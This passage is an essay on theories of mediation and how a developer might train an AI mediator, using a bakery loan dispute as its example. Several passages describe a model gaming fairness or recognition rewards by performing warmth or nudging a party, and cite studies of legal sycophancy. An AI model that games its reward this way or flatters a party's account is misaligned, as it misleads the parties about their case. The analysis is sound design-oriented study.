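A measure can predict behaviour well without being worth pursuing. The best moral argument for pursuing perceived fairness is that the dispute belongs to the parties. Ana and Ben have to live with whatever happens, and if both say the mediator handled it fairly, an outsider who disagrees needs some standing to overrule them. In *Procedure*, LaTour, Houlden and colleagues similarly claim that a democracy can identify acceptable procedures only after considering how participants perceive them.

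In *If Portia Were a Mediator*, Hyman and Love (2002) also apply the idea to outcomes. They hold that the parties are responsible for a just outcome, and that the mediator helps them see that more than one view of what is just can be legitimate.

Critics reply that people without legal training may settle for less than they deserve. Irvine answers that nobody can know what a court would have awarded without taking evidence and hearing both accounts, by which point "one may as well run the trial". He also objects to the assumption that people who don't know the law cannot reason about justice. His interviewees talked about compensation, punishment, deterrence and sympathy for the other side, much as a judge might. Two claimants also distinguished a fair settlement from a complete victory. One, who settled for considerably less than her claim, said, "I think I got more than justice", because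 the man had learned that he couldn't get away with it. The other thought he had got justice too, but added that absolute justice would have been the full amount.

Another of Irvine's interviews shows a limit of this argument. One claimant said that the only reason anyone would accept a vastly reduced sum was a mediator's warning that court was a 50/50 gamble. A judgment of fairness, like a signature, is only as sound as the advice behind it. Ana is the best judge of whether she had a proper chance to speak, but she has no special authority on whether Ben's payment reached her account.

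### The double-edged sword

MacCoun calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword". The wish for a voice and dignity helps people cooperate when they cannot all have what they want, but it also lets those in charge win acceptance while conceding little. He describes a settlement conference where the lawyers had agreed on terms without their clients. The plaintiff's lawyer worried that his client would refuse, because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story and then accepted the settlement. An insurance executive once asked MacCoun how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest their claims.

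A model rewarded for fairness ratings could learn to restate Ana's feelings warmly at every turn and then make the proposal it would have made anyway. This is close to sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users they are right, except that the model need not agree with her. Mediation may be especially open to this problem. Experiments by Lind and Kees van den Bos suggest that people rely on the process as a clue when they can't judge the outcome, and Ana will never learn what a court would have given her.

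One reply is that the woman in the courtroom wanted to tell a judge her story, and did. Another is that psychologists often regard coming to terms with what one cannot change as healthy. That is a fair defence if the settlement was a good one, but the anecdote leaves this open, and she could have changed the terms by refusing them.

Hildreth and colleagues suggest that a token hearing may backfire because it raises hopes that the outcome then disappoints. Their data offer little support for this. Having a say made a significant difference to reactions only among the losers, whose hopes had been disappointed.

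More reassuringly, the effect has limits. Skitka and Houston found that when people had independent evidence of a defendant's innocence, they considered a conviction unfair even if the trial had been proper. Ben would probably feel the same about a $6,000 payment once he had read his bank statements, but people who never see such evidence don't have this protection.

MacCoun's remedy is to compare people's perceived influence with their actual influence. A developer using simulated parties can rerun the bakery dispute with a different account from Ana, perhaps one in which she mentions that she needs the money for rent, and see whether the mediator's proposals change. If they stay the same whatever she says, her high rating is evidence of little more than the model's politeness.

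## The case for changing how the parties deal with each other

Ana and Ben could settle the loan, agree that the mediator had been fair, and still not be speaking when they light the ovens the next morning. Robert Baruch Bush, a law professor, and Joseph Folger, a social scientist, developed transformative mediation because they thought mediators were neglecting how the parties deal with each other. In *Transformative Mediation*, a self-assessment of their work, Folger and Bush (2014) recall comparing stories in 1990 about the community disputes they had mediated. Both remembered best the cases in which people came in looking "small and closed" and left seeming "bigger and more open".

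### Conflict as a breakdown in interaction

Bush and Folger (2010), in *Transformative Mediation*, a chapter reprinted from the 2005 edition of *The Promise of Mediation*, start from the claim that conflict makes people feel weak and become self-absorbed. They feel confused, indecisive and no longer in control, and they grow suspicious of the other person and closed to that person's point of view. Ana used to be decisive about money. Now she can't decide whether to sue, and some nights she wonders whether Ben did pay and she forgot. When he comes in late on a Tuesday, she takes it as proof that he is a sponger as well as a cheat.

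These two states reinforce each other. The weaker Ana feels, the more hostile she is to Ben, and he responds in kind, which makes her feel weaker still. Bush and Folger believe that this spiral bothers people more than whatever they are fighting over, and that it can do lasting damage even if they sign an agreement.

Two kinds of shift reverse the spiral. Empowerment is a move from weakness to strength: a party becomes calmer, clearer about what they want and better able to decide. Ana can become stronger in this sense without gaining bargaining power over Ben. Recognition is a move from self-absorption to responsiveness: a party becomes more open to how the other sees things. Ana can recognize Ben's point of view and still think he owes her $12,000. Empowerment usually comes first, because people who feel vulnerable rarely reach out to an opponent. Parties often slip back when they get to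 a more painful subject.

The mediator supports these shifts when the parties begin to make them, but must not try to produce them. A mediator who tries to get Ana to see Ben's side takes control of the conversation away from her, which undermines the strength she needs to see it for herself. The mediator also does not steer the parties toward a deal. Bush and Folger expect that people who are thinking clearly and listening to each other will very likely find acceptable terms on their own, if any exist.

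All this assumes that people in conflict want to repair the way they deal with each other, and that they are able to. As evidence that they want to, Bush and Folger cite a study in which people described conflict in metaphors. Almost all the negative metaphors expressed either powerlessness or alienation from the other person. They also cite the research on procedural justice, and interpret people's wish for a voice as a wish to escape those two feelings. That is plausible, but Lind and Tyler's explanation, that people look for signs of where they stand, fits the research at least as well. Bush and Folger say openly that they are relying on belief, not research, when they explain why people mind the spiral so much. They believe that everyone's sense of identity combines autonomy with connection to others, and that conflict threatens both.

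### Changes since the first edition

Cris Currie's *Transformation To What?* describes the 1994 edition, subtitled *Responding to Conflict Through Empowerment and Recognition*, as promising moral growth. The 2005 edition has a more modest aim. It defines mediation as a process in which a third party helps people treat each other constructively instead of destructively while they discuss the issues and possible resolutions. The mediator now works on how the parties interact and leaves any improvement in their characters to them.

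The later edition also puts more emphasis on empowerment relative to recognition. Folger and Bush say the first edition did not make it clear enough that empowerment is the cornerstone. As a result, some mediators pursued recognition without respecting the parties' own choices, presumably by coaxing them to be understanding. The later edition also draws on experience from a large United States Postal Service program that was not yet national in 1994.

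### One moment in the bakery, twice

Suppose that, an hour into the session, Ana says, "I'm in there at four every morning while he's asleep, and now he's calling me a liar. I've had enough." Ben looks at the table.

A problem-solving mediator notices an interest in the first half of the remark. She says the early shifts clearly matter to Ana, as well as the money, and asks Ben whether he could be flexible about them. Ben says he wakes early anyway and could take two a week. The mediator points out that they both want the bakery to do well and asks how the shifts might affect the loan figure. Within half an hour they have the trade that raised their joint gain from $600 to $2,100, and nobody has mentioned the word "liar" again.

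*Changing the Quality of Conflict Interaction* (Bush and Pope, 2002) describes a technique called reflection, in which a transformative mediator repeats what a party has said, keeping close to the party's own words and not softening them. The mediator might say to Ana, "You're in there at four every morning while he's asleep, he's calling you a liar, and you've had enough," and then wait. Ana may repeat it more angrily, or she may correct herself and say that Ben never actually called her a liar. He said she had forgotten, and that frightened her because for a moment she thought he might be right. Ben may then say that he has felt like a thief in his own shop since the spring. When they run out of things to say, the mediator summarizes everything, including the points on which they flatly disagree, and asks what they want to do next. They might talk about the shifts or the loan, or they might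 go home.

Bush and Pope describe several of the problem-solving mediator's moves as "directive impulses", including looking for underlying issues and stressing common ground. They think that telling two people how much they share tends to hide real differences between them. USPS's *Transformative mediation* draws a similar contrast for postal employees. The rival mediator it describes is rather crude, though, leading the parties away from emotion and counting only signed agreements as success, whereas a good facilitative mediator would probably have let Ana finish.

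The transformative mediator also would not ask whether anyone had checked with the bank. Bush and Pope say mediators should not use questions to gather information, because the parties have what they need or will discover it "in due course". Once Ana admits she might have forgotten, she or Ben may well think of the bank record. But if neither does, the mediator will not raise it, and that could cost Ben several thousand dollars.

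### The Postal Service program

In the early 1990s, postal employees were filing some 30,000 informal discrimination complaints a year, according to a *New York Times* article reprinted in Bingham (2003), *Mediation at Work*. The Postal Service says its mediation program, REDRESS (Resolve Employment Disputes Reach Equitable Solutions Swiftly), grew out of the settlement of a class action by employees in northern Florida. The first pilots, from 1994, used facilitative mediators. When the program went national in 1998, the Postal Service required the transformative model. By 2004, the program was handling 11,663 cases a year.

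The main evaluation is Bingham, Hallberlin and colleagues (2009), *Dispute System Design and Justice in Employment Dispute Resolution*. Mediation was voluntary for the employee who complained and compulsory for the supervisor. It took place during working hours, usually within two or three weeks of a request. Employees could bring a lawyer, a union official or a friend, and could still pursue a formal complaint afterwards. The Postal Service paid outside mediators, who first took the 20-hour course described in USPS's *How REDRESS works* and had to demonstrate the skills it taught.

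Bingham and colleagues give a practical reason for choosing this model. Employers win most discrimination complaints, so an honest evaluative mediator would have to tell most employees that their case was weak. Employees might well see this as bias, since their employer was paying the mediator. A mediator who never evaluates a case avoids this problem. The argument applies equally to an AI mediator that an employer or online marketplace supplies for its own disputes.

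The Postal Service also rewarded participation in mediation, not settlement. It set its districts a target for the share of employees offered mediation who accepted, and made participation a factor in some managers' bonuses. The target rose from 70 to 75 percent, and participation reached 88.1 percent in the 2004 fiscal year. Bingham and colleagues explain that a target for settlements would have tempted staff to talk people with difficult cases out of mediating. The Postal Service also did not hire or fire mediators based on how many cases they closed. Participation is still a proxy measure, and it gave staff a reason to pressure reluctant employees into a session, but it didn't give mediators a reason to push for a settlement.

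Researchers at Indiana University analysed 227,196 surveys that participants filled in as they left their sessions between 1999 and 2006. More than three-quarters of participants responded.

| Answer in the exit survey | Employees who complained | Supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the process | 91.2% | 91.6% |
| Satisfied with the mediator | 96.5% | 96.9% |
| Satisfied with the outcome | 64.2% | 69.5% |
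| The other person listened to me | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| I acknowledged the other person's view as legitimate | 61.9% | 70.9% |
| The other person acknowledged mine | 49.3% | 47.0% |

The last two rows come closest to measuring recognition. About 71 percent of supervisors said they had acknowledged the employee's view, but only 49 percent of employees said their supervisor had done so. The figures for supervisors' apologies were closer, with 30.9 percent of supervisors saying they had apologized and 29.1 percent of employees saying they had received an apology.

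In fiscal year 2004, 54.4 percent of cases settled during mediation and 72.3 percent were closed. The closure rate also counts disputes that settled within the next 30 days and complaints that the employee dropped or did not pursue, even if the employee gave up in disgust.

Formal complaints fell from more than 14,000 in 1997 to around 8,500 in 2003. In each district they began to fall when the program arrived, which makes a national cause such as the economy a less likely explanation. But any form of mediation that closes cases at the informal stage will reduce the number that become formal. Informal complaints also fell, by 30 percent from their peak after adjusting for workforce size, and 40 percent fewer people filed complaints. These declines are better evidence that people were handling conflict differently.

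### How much of this is due to the model

Bingham and colleagues report that satisfaction was also high in the early pilots, which used facilitative mediation. They also describe a 1994 evaluation of mediation at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency whose mediators typically use evaluative techniques. There, 66 percent of the people who brought complaints and 72 percent of supervisors were satisfied with the outcome, against 64 and 70 percent in REDRESS. The cases and the employer were different, but these figures give no evidence that transformative mediation leaves people more satisfied than other kinds.

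The evidence on relations at work is more encouraging, though thinner. Researchers interviewed a little over 200 employees in San Francisco, New York and Cleveland before the program and a similar number two years after. Among those who had been through REDRESS, 41 percent of ordinary employees and 51 percent of supervisors said their relationship with the other person was better afterwards. The figures were 20 and 22 percent for the union grievance procedure, and 11 and 16 percent for the traditional discrimination process. Because these are adversarial procedures, the comparison supports mediation in general more than this kind of mediation. People who chose to mediate may also have been on better terms to begin with.

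The same interviews produced mixed results about the wider workplace. The share of ordinary employees who said their supervisors dealt with conflict by yelling, arguing, disciplining or intimidating fell from 17 percent before the program to 3 percent afterwards. But the share who mentioned firing as a form of discipline rose from 2 to 11 percent. After the program, 53 percent of supervisors thought management was willing to resolve differences cooperatively, but only 28 percent of the people they supervised agreed.

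It is also hard to know how closely the mediators followed the model. Most participants reported no directive behaviour, but 32 percent of the employees who complained said that their mediator had evaluated the strengths and weaknesses of their case, and 15 percent felt pressure to settle. The *Times* article describes a session that both camps could claim as a success. A supervisor and an employee yelled at each other for an hour and a half about the employee's lateness. When they fell quiet, the mediator pointed out how much they had in common, which Bush and Pope advise against, and the two women went back to arguing. Later one told the other, more or less, that she had never lied and always said what she meant, and they soon reached an understanding. The employee had been late because she had trouble finding care for her asthmatic child.

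The sessions were confidential, so the researchers could not record them, and Folger and Bush concede that most of the evidence is self-reports from parties and mediators. They add that nobody has yet done the studies that would best show whether interactions changed. Some of the evaluators also had ties to the program. Cynthia Hallberlin, who co-wrote the 2009 evaluation with three others, used to manage it, and Bush helped design the mediators' training.

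### People come for a solution

Most people who go to a mediator want to end a dispute, and they may resent being offered a better conversation instead. Bush and Pope accept that clients usually talk about saving time and money and staying out of court, but argue that these aims reflect a deeper wish to feel in control and to stop behaving badly toward the other person. This argument is awkward for them because one of the ten "hallmarks" of transformative practice is that the parties know best. If Ana says she came about the $12,000, a mediator who follows that principle should probably believe her.

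Folger and Bush give a better reply, calling it a "persistent myth" that their model devalues settlement. Parties often arrive wanting an agreement, and the mediator supports them in working toward one. The mediator avoids preferring any outcome, because that preference would start to influence what the parties decide. The REDRESS figures partly support this reply, since more than half of the cases settled even though the mediator was not supposed to aim for settlement.

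So the parties can still reach agreements under this model, but the mediator withholds some help. If Ana and Ben never think of trading shifts for money, a transformative mediator will not suggest it, and they will be $1,500 worse off between them than they could have been. Folger and Bush would accept that loss. They write that building people's capacity to deal with conflict takes priority over other goals, such as generating solutions or ensuring justice.

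### Therapy and moral growth

That ranking leads to the complaint that transformative mediators are really offering therapy, or moral improvement, to people who didn't ask for it. The two authors partly blame the name "transformative", which they hesitated over from the start and now say continually hinders understanding of the model. They respond that the mediator never forces anyone to be understanding, and that the parties decide what to talk about and when to stop.

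This is a good answer to the charge of preaching, since a mediator who only reflects what Ana says has little opportunity to lecture her. It is a less complete answer to the question of what mediation is for. Bush and Folger also argue that transformative mediation benefits the public by giving people practice in self-determination and consideration for others, in a society they describe as dependent on experts and divided by race, gender and class. That may be a good reason for a government to fund mediation, but it is not why Ana and Ben came.

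In 1999 the law lecturer Jeffrey Seul made a more technical objection, which Currie summarizes. It drew on the psychologist Robert Kegan's account of how adults develop. In Kegan's Interpersonal phase, people define themselves through their relationships and struggle to make their own decisions. In the Institutional phase, they have a firm identity and set of beliefs but can't see the limits of either. In the Interindividual phase, they can step back from their own beliefs without feeling they are losing themselves. Moving from one phase to the next takes years, and apparently fewer than 6 percent of adults reach the last.

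Seul thought Bush and Folger were asking everyone to behave as if they had reached it. People in the Interpersonal phase, who he thought were the most likely to need a mediator, properly recognize the other side's needs mainly as a way of meeting their own. Problem-solving mediators ask them to do just that, so he concluded that the two approaches need not conflict. He also pointed out that if Ana and Ben were in different phases, a mediator would struggle to give each of them suitable support and stay impartial.

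Much of this does not apply to the later texts. In the 2005 edition, weakness and strength are relative to how the person was before the conflict, so the mediator is helping Ana get back to her usual self, which does not take years. Another hallmark is that small steps count. Seul's point still matters to anyone who wants to measure recognition, because "I can see why he needed the money" may be a large step for one person and an empty courtesy from another.

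### Commercial disputes

Transformative mediation seems to fit family and workplace quarrels best, because the people involved have to keep dealing with each other. In Pynchon (2005), *Can Transformative Mediation Work In Commercial Litigation?*, a Los Angeles litigator and mediator puts the opposing case directly to Bush and Folger. She says most lawyers want a neutral opinion on the case followed by a couple of hours of bargaining through a third party, and her clients mostly want to win.

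Bush replies that the neutral opinion is worth less than it seems. He argues that an evaluative mediator can't compel evidence and has to rely on parties who are hiding things, so the lawyers still have to judge whether the prediction is any good. In a free discussion, he says, they would learn more about the case and about what the other side would actually accept. Folger describes the head of a food distribution company whose mediator would not let him raise certain issues with a supplier and made him feel foolish for caring about them. The man said he would never encourage his lawyer to use mediation again. This is a fair criticism of bad evaluative mediation, but neither man offers more than anecdotes to show that companies do better with transformative mediation.

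In *Transformative Mediation* (Galton, Kovach and colleagues, 2016), four experienced mediators recall that some colleagues who settle lawsuits treated "transformative" almost as a dirty word. The four mediators think that even in commercial disputes, people need to trust each other a little before they can agree. Some of them therefore use parts of the transformative model when the parties seem to want it, and drop it when the parties have other goals.

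Bush and Folger reject this compromise. They accept that other theories of mediation may be valid, but do not believe a mediator can coherently practise more than one at a time. In 2014 they acknowledged that transformative mediation was still a minority practice, and counted it as a failure that they had not convinced more of the field that practice needs a coherent theory. If they are right about coherence, a reward that combines points for settlement and recognition would train a muddled mediator. But the session about the late employee suggests that real mediators, at least sometimes, mix the two approaches without much harm.

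### Could a developer train for it?

A developer who favors this theory could optimize for the quality of the interaction during the session or the quality of the relationship a year later. Bush and Folger care about the interaction. They wrote in 2014 that their approach is "relational" but has no "relationship" orientation, because people may decide to part and can do so decently. Ana and Ben might decide in a good session, calmly and with some regret, that they should sell the bakery. If a model were rewarded only when the parties were still partners a year later, that session would be scored as a failure, and the model would learn to keep people together whether or not they wanted to be.

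Asking each party how they handled their most recent disagreement would be closer to the theory. But the answers would come too late for training, and follow-up studies would have to show whether the effects of one session last that long.

The interaction itself is easier to observe. In case studies of postal mediations, Folger and two colleagues saw people move from strong emotion to calm, and from talking about the other person to talking with them. An LLM judge could look for such changes between the start and end of a transcript, and some AI systems already score shifts like these.

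But the theory forbids the mediator from trying to produce them. Suppose a model mediates the bakery dispute eight times and gets a reward of 1 whenever Ana acknowledges Ben's point of view. In four runs it asks her, "Can you see why Ben might feel accused?" and she says yes every time. In the other four it reflects back what she says and waits, and she acknowledges his view on her own once. The average reward is 1 with the question and 0.25 without it, so the model learns to ask the question. Ana's "yes" may be sincere, but she may also be saying it because the mediator seems to expect it.

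A supporter of the theory could still defend such a reward. Bush and Folger object to steering during a session, but they need not object to how the mediator was trained. If following the parties leads to more genuine recognition than nudging them, a reward for genuine recognition should teach a model to follow. Training a model this way would be a good test of the theory, but it would need a measure that can distinguish recognition from politeness. One option, based on the REDRESS surveys, is to ask the person on the receiving end. Ben's answer to "Did Ana acknowledge your point of view?" is probably more informative than Ana's own account or a judge's reading of the transcript, although a model could learn to stage acknowledgments that convince him too.

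The developer could instead reward the mediator's conduct: whether it accurately reflected what the parties said, left decisions to them and refrained from predicting who would win. Bingham and colleagues checked human mediators similarly, by asking participants what the mediator had done. Rewarding conduct fits the theory best, because it never rewards the model for steering Ana in any direction. But the reward would be just as high in sessions where following the parties' lead didn't help them, so the developer would have to be confident that the method works. The Postal Service's results are good evidence that it works about as well as other kinds of mediation, but much weaker evidence that it works better.

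## The case for truth and legal rights

People who put truth and legal rights first think a resolution should follow what happened and what the law entitles each side to. They would consider it a bad result if Ben paid a debt he did not owe because the mediator never asked about the bank record, even if both partners signed the agreement and were satisfied with it, and the kitchen became calmer.

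### What the bank record changes

In the first settlement-zone calculation, Ana and Ben could agree on any payment between $5,700 and $6,300. Now suppose Ben finds his old statements and shows Ana the transfer. Both put her chance of winning at 5 percent, since a judge might still decide the money was for something else. Court would still cost each of them $1,500.

- Ana expects court to bring her 0.05 × $12,000 − $1,500 = −$900.
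- Ben expects court to cost him 0.05 × $12,000 + $1,500 = $2,100.

| | Before the record | After the record |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's chance of winning, as she sees it | 60% | 5% |
| Ana's chance of winning, as Ben sees it | 40% | 5% |
| Range of possible payments | $5,700 to $6,300 | −$900 to $2,100 |
| Midpoint | $6,000 | $600 |
| Joint gain, by the partners' own estimates | $600 | $3,000 |
| Counts as a settlement | Yes | Yes |

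The negative figure means that Ana would do better to pay Ben $900 than to sue him. She can instead drop the claim for free. Once Ben realizes that a lawsuit would lose her money, he has little reason to pay even the $600, so she may drop the claim.

If she signs a paper saying so, that counts toward the settlement rate exactly as the $6,000 payment does. If she apologizes and goes home without signing anything, the case counts as a failure.

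Joint gain does rise, from $600 to $3,000, but it rises because the partners now agree about the odds, and any shared estimate would have the same effect. A mediator who persuaded both of them that the case was a coin toss would also produce a joint gain of $3,000, with a settlement midpoint of $6,000. The error shows up only when someone measures each partner's gain against an accurate estimate of their alternative. Ben's alternative was to go to court at an expected cost of $2,100, so the $6,000 settlement leaves him $3,900 worse off. A developer who writes simulated disputes knows whether Ben paid and can calculate this loss, but in a real dispute someone first has to find out whether he paid.

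### Fiss's four premises

The Yale law professor Owen Fiss wrote *Against Settlement* in 1984, when settling lawsuits was popular. Harvard's president, Derek Bok, wanted law schools to teach "the gentler arts of reconciliation and accommodation". Fiss thought that people like Bok pictured every lawsuit as a quarrel between two neighbours of roughly equal means who ask a stranger for help, and he objected to this picture on four grounds.

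**Unequal resources.** A poorer party may lack the information needed to predict the result, need the money at once, or be unable to pay for a lawsuit. Poorer plaintiffs bear the cost of a trial even if they settle, because the defendant can estimate that cost and offer that much less. In the same way, the cost of covering her shifts lowered Ana's settlement. A judge can help the weaker side by asking questions and calling witnesses. Fiss admits that this helps only a little, but he sees a difference in principle between accepting inequalities of wealth and trying to counter them.

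Consent to a settlement is often doubtful because the person who agrees is not the person who bears the result. An insurer may settle against its customer's interests, and a chief executive may settle to keep embarrassing facts from the shareholders. The representative of a large group of plaintiffs is usually self-appointed. This premise hardly applies to Ana and Ben, who speak for themselves.

Some disputes, such as divorces and school desegregation cases, return to court for years. If the parties settled, the judge supervising the case has no findings to work from. American meat packers agreed to a court order in 1920, and in 1960 a judge had to decide whether the danger that prompted it had passed, although no trial had established what the danger was. If Ana and Ben settle for $6,000 and quarrel over the accounts next year, they still won't know whether Ben repaid the loan.

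**The loss of public judgment.** Fiss thinks the job of judges, as public officials, is to interpret and enforce the values in the constitution and the statutes. Settling a school case may bring peace without racial equality. He concludes that "when the parties settle, society gets less than what appears".

*Three Things To Be Against* (2010) suggests that committed supporters of settlement might hear Fiss's title as an attack on agreement itself and wonder whether the next article will be called "Against Autonomy". Fiss opposes institutions promoting settlement wholesale. He does not want to force anyone to litigate, which he says would interfere with the parties' autonomy.

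An AI mediator could settle disputes on a very large scale without stopping the wrongdoing that causes them. Suppose a landlord wrongly keeps an $800 deposit from each of 1,000 tenants, and a model settles each complaint for $400. Every tenant may be glad to get something, but the landlord keeps $400,000, no court rules on the practice, and the next tenants lose their deposits too.

One objection is that most disputes are not like this. Fiss answers that cases with one of his four problems probably dominate the courts' work, though this is a guess. His better answer is that such cases are hard to identify in advance, because the problems come from things like the parties' wealth, which the subject of a dispute does not reveal. For example, a loan dispute between two bakers can look harmless even when one of them needs the money for rent.

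### Disputes about truth and disputes about shares

*A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* (Sevier, 2020) summarizes a 1978 article in which Thibaut and Walker, the founders of procedural justice research, tried to sort disputes by what the parties need from the answer. In a "cognitive conflict", everyone gains from the correct answer, as in an ideal scientific inquiry. In a "conflict of interest", one side's gain is the other's loss, so no answer will seem correct to both, and the goal is a just division. They thought a neutral investigator should handle cognitive conflicts, while conflicts of interest called for an adversarial procedure in which the parties present their own evidence.

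They put almost all lawsuits in the second group, including disputes over who committed a crime. On this view, the facts of a lawsuit matter mainly because they help decide how to divide what is at stake. That seems wrong for the bakery, where the just division of the $12,000 depends almost entirely on whether Ben paid.

The public also seems to disagree with them. In Sevier's experiments, people saw a "whodunit" murder case as far more about truth than about justice. They saw the liability phase of a trial as mainly about truth and the punishment phase as mainly about just allocation. They were also more willing to accept a tribunal's decision when its procedure suited the purpose of the dispute.

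Thibaut and Walker proposed two stages for the rare disputes they considered mixed, one for the facts and another for the division. This would suit Ana and Ben well, since they could check with the bank first and then bargain over the shifts and whatever remained of the claim.

An experiment by Lind, Thibaut and Walker, which Sevier describes, also gives a reason not to leave the first stage to the parties. Some people gathered facts for one side, and others gathered them as neutral investigators. Those working for a side passed on almost none of the facts that hurt it, while the neutral investigators passed on good and bad facts at about the same rate. If Ana had found the bank record herself, Ben might never have heard of it.

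### A fair hearing and an unjust result

Fox (1999), in *Psycholegal Scholarship's Contribution to False Consciousness About Injustice*, accuses research on procedural justice of helping to hide this kind of wrong. By false consciousness he means mistaken beliefs that work against the interests of the people who hold them. He argues that procedures that look fair often are not, and that even when they are, the rules may have already fixed the outcome, so the hearing only makes it easier to accept. He adds that researchers sometimes go from finding that people care more about procedure than about outcomes to advising that they should, partly because just outcomes are hard to define and deliver.

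Tom Tyler had conceded much of this. Fox quotes a passage in which Tyler and two colleagues warn that a government might find it easier to make people feel fairly treated than to fix what is wrong. Tyler argued in his defence that he could not tell from his studies whether a disappointed person deserved better, since some people lose because they have a weak case. That limit is reasonable for a survey researcher to accept but a problem in a training target, because a model rewarded only for perceived fairness would get the same score whether or not Ben owed the money.

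The standard objection to talk of false consciousness is that it is patronizing, and Fox takes this objection seriously. In the bakery case, though, nobody has to claim to understand Ben's interests better than he does, because he would change his own mind if he saw the statement.

Fox's views are hard to use in support of an AI mediator that predicts court judgments, because he thinks the law itself is often unjust. Truth and legal rights can also conflict. If Ben had never repaid the loan but Ana had missed the legal deadline for suing, she would be right about the facts but would lose in court. A developer who rewards "accuracy" therefore has to decide whether that means accuracy about the facts or about legal rights.

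### Facts nobody can find, and facts nobody wants

Much of what people fight about is never recorded. No document will show whether Ben was contemptuous when he said Ana had forgotten, or how much four o'clock starts are worth. The law may be just as unclear. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) forecast the outcomes of American civil cases from the court papers. In the hardest cases, richer information about the facts, the judge and the lawyers did not improve the forecasts. The forecasts also did not become more certain, on average, as a case of a given length went on.

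This supports the view that many disputes stay uncertain, but it does not show that they are impossible to resolve. Lera and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the law was unclear or the file lacked information that the parties had. An unread bank statement is an example of such missing information.

The parties may also prefer ending the dispute to establishing the facts. Ana might not want to learn that she forgot a $12,000 payment, and Ben might pay something to avoid a week of going through old accounts. Adults can reasonably make that choice, but only if they know there is something to look for. The money and time needed to look also matter. Hiring an accountant for $4,000 to investigate a $12,000 loan would probably be a mistake, but checking a bank statement takes ten minutes and moves the midpoint by $5,400.

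### Can a mediator assess the facts and stay neutral?

Most mediators would object that a mediator who declares that Ben paid has taken his side. Ana will stop confiding in the mediator, and the process, which depends on trust, will probably collapse.

Evaluative mediators answer that neutrality means treating the parties even-handedly, and that not every remark has to help both equally. A mediator who tells Ana that her proof is weak is being even-handed if she would have told Ben just as plainly that his was. Staying silent would favour Ana at Ben's expense. Most importantly, the mediator's opinion doesn't bind Ana, who can reject it, ask a lawyer or go to court anyway. Florida's rule of 2000 came close to this position.

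The answer is sound in principle, but it depends on the quality of the opinion. One of Irvine's Scottish claimants described a warning that court is a 50/50 gamble. That warning is also an evaluation, and a mediator can give it without reading any documents. The answer also depends on who is paying the mediator, which is one reason the Postal Service avoided evaluation.

A mediator can often avoid the problem by asking for evidence and leaving the partners to interpret it. She can ask, "Has either of you checked with the bank?" without taking a view on who is right. If the evidence is clear, the partners can learn from it most of what an evaluation would have told them.

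### How well AI systems assess claims

Language models do well when they can look up the answer. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration* (2026) examined disputes on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Holders of a digital token normally vote on how to settle a disputed bet. Advanced models with access to public information closely matched the final rulings.

Forecasting the outcome of a lawsuit is harder. Lera and colleagues used 102,721 cases from 12 states and predicted at each new filing whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. A language model extracted information from the documents, and a separate statistical model made the forecast, relying mostly on how similar earlier cases had ended. The forecasts were right 61 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for always guessing "settlement". Forecasts that gave a win or a loss more than a 90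 percent chance were right 95 to 97 percent of the time, but only about one document in twenty received a forecast that confident. An AI mediator built this way could make firm predictions about a few disputes and should be tentative about most of the others.

Even an accurate forecast may not show what a party is owed. Lera and colleagues note that some outcomes may be predictable because of who the parties are. Many state court cases are routine claims by large companies against people without lawyers. A forecast that such a person will probably lose may be right, but giving it to her may also perpetuate the inequality that Fiss criticized.

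Language models' legal reasoning has been weaker than their knowledge of facts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models sat the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They averaged 72 percent for factual correctness but below 40 percent for the accuracy of their legal reasoning. One examiner commented that the work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Newer models are stronger, so the gap between the two scores is probably more informative than the scores themselves. The gap has not closed everywhere. In *ChJGBench* (2026), models drafting Chinese court judgments generally scored lower on civil cases than on criminal ones.

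*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to a mediator's work because it includes an interview. Legal experts rewrote 461 Chinese and American cases in two versions, one giving the client's beliefs and the other the court's findings. Each of 26 models questioned a simulated client who knew only the first version, then wrote a legal memo. A panel of LLM judges used the second version to help score the interview and the memo. The best model, GPT-5.5, covered 84 percent of the relevant facts but scored only 58 percent on asking the follow-up questions that the experts thought necessary. Its legal reasoning score, which measures the quality of the analysis rather than the share of cases it got right, was 0.562 out of 1.

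Two of the failures that Zhang and colleagues found would matter in a caucus. Models turned clients' unverified stories into analysis that favoured those clients, a legal form of sycophancy. They also did worse with clients who were deferential or said little, and those clients need the most help. A mediator also hears the other side, but this helps only if it uses what Ben says to test what Ana says.

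False documents are another danger. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that larger models were less able to resist misleading material that looked authoritative. On one index of resistance, Llama 3.1 scored 46.9 and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS only 8.66. Some models resisted better when asked to pick out the incorrect answer. A developer might therefore have the model look for flaws in each side's evidence before it forms a view.

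Some evidence supports using an LLM judge to score the legal side of a mediation. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) compared a model's scores with those of legal experts on 50 simulated cases for each measure. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.672 for litigation risk and 0.358 for the parties' satisfaction. The experts' agreement with one another about satisfaction was also low (0.344). Legal risk may therefore be easier to score consistently than how the parties feel, but agreement with experts about a transcript doesn't establish whether Ben paid.

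### When each side brings its own AI

Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy point out that the parties may have consulted an AI system before the mediation starts. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* say this makes cases harder to settle, because their clients arrive with unrealistic expectations and wrong or irrelevant case law. These are the impressions of people with a stake in the matter, since the same lawyers complain that clients now second-guess their advice.

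Still, a model that accepts a user's account could plausibly make their claim seem stronger than it is. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who bring federal lawsuits without a lawyer, gives such sycophancy as one possible reason people file weak claims. It also suggests that AI may make their complaints look more formal without improving the underlying case.

Suppose Ana and Ben each describe the loan to a chatbot, and each hears that they have a 70 percent chance of winning. Ana now wants at least 0.7 × $12,000 − $1,500 = $6,900, and Ben will pay at most 0.3 × $12,000 + $1,500 = $5,100. The $600 zone has become an $1,800 gap. Giving both partners the same estimate would close that gap even if the estimate were wrong, so a developer has to check the estimate's accuracy separately from whether it helps people settle.

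## The case for each party's autonomy

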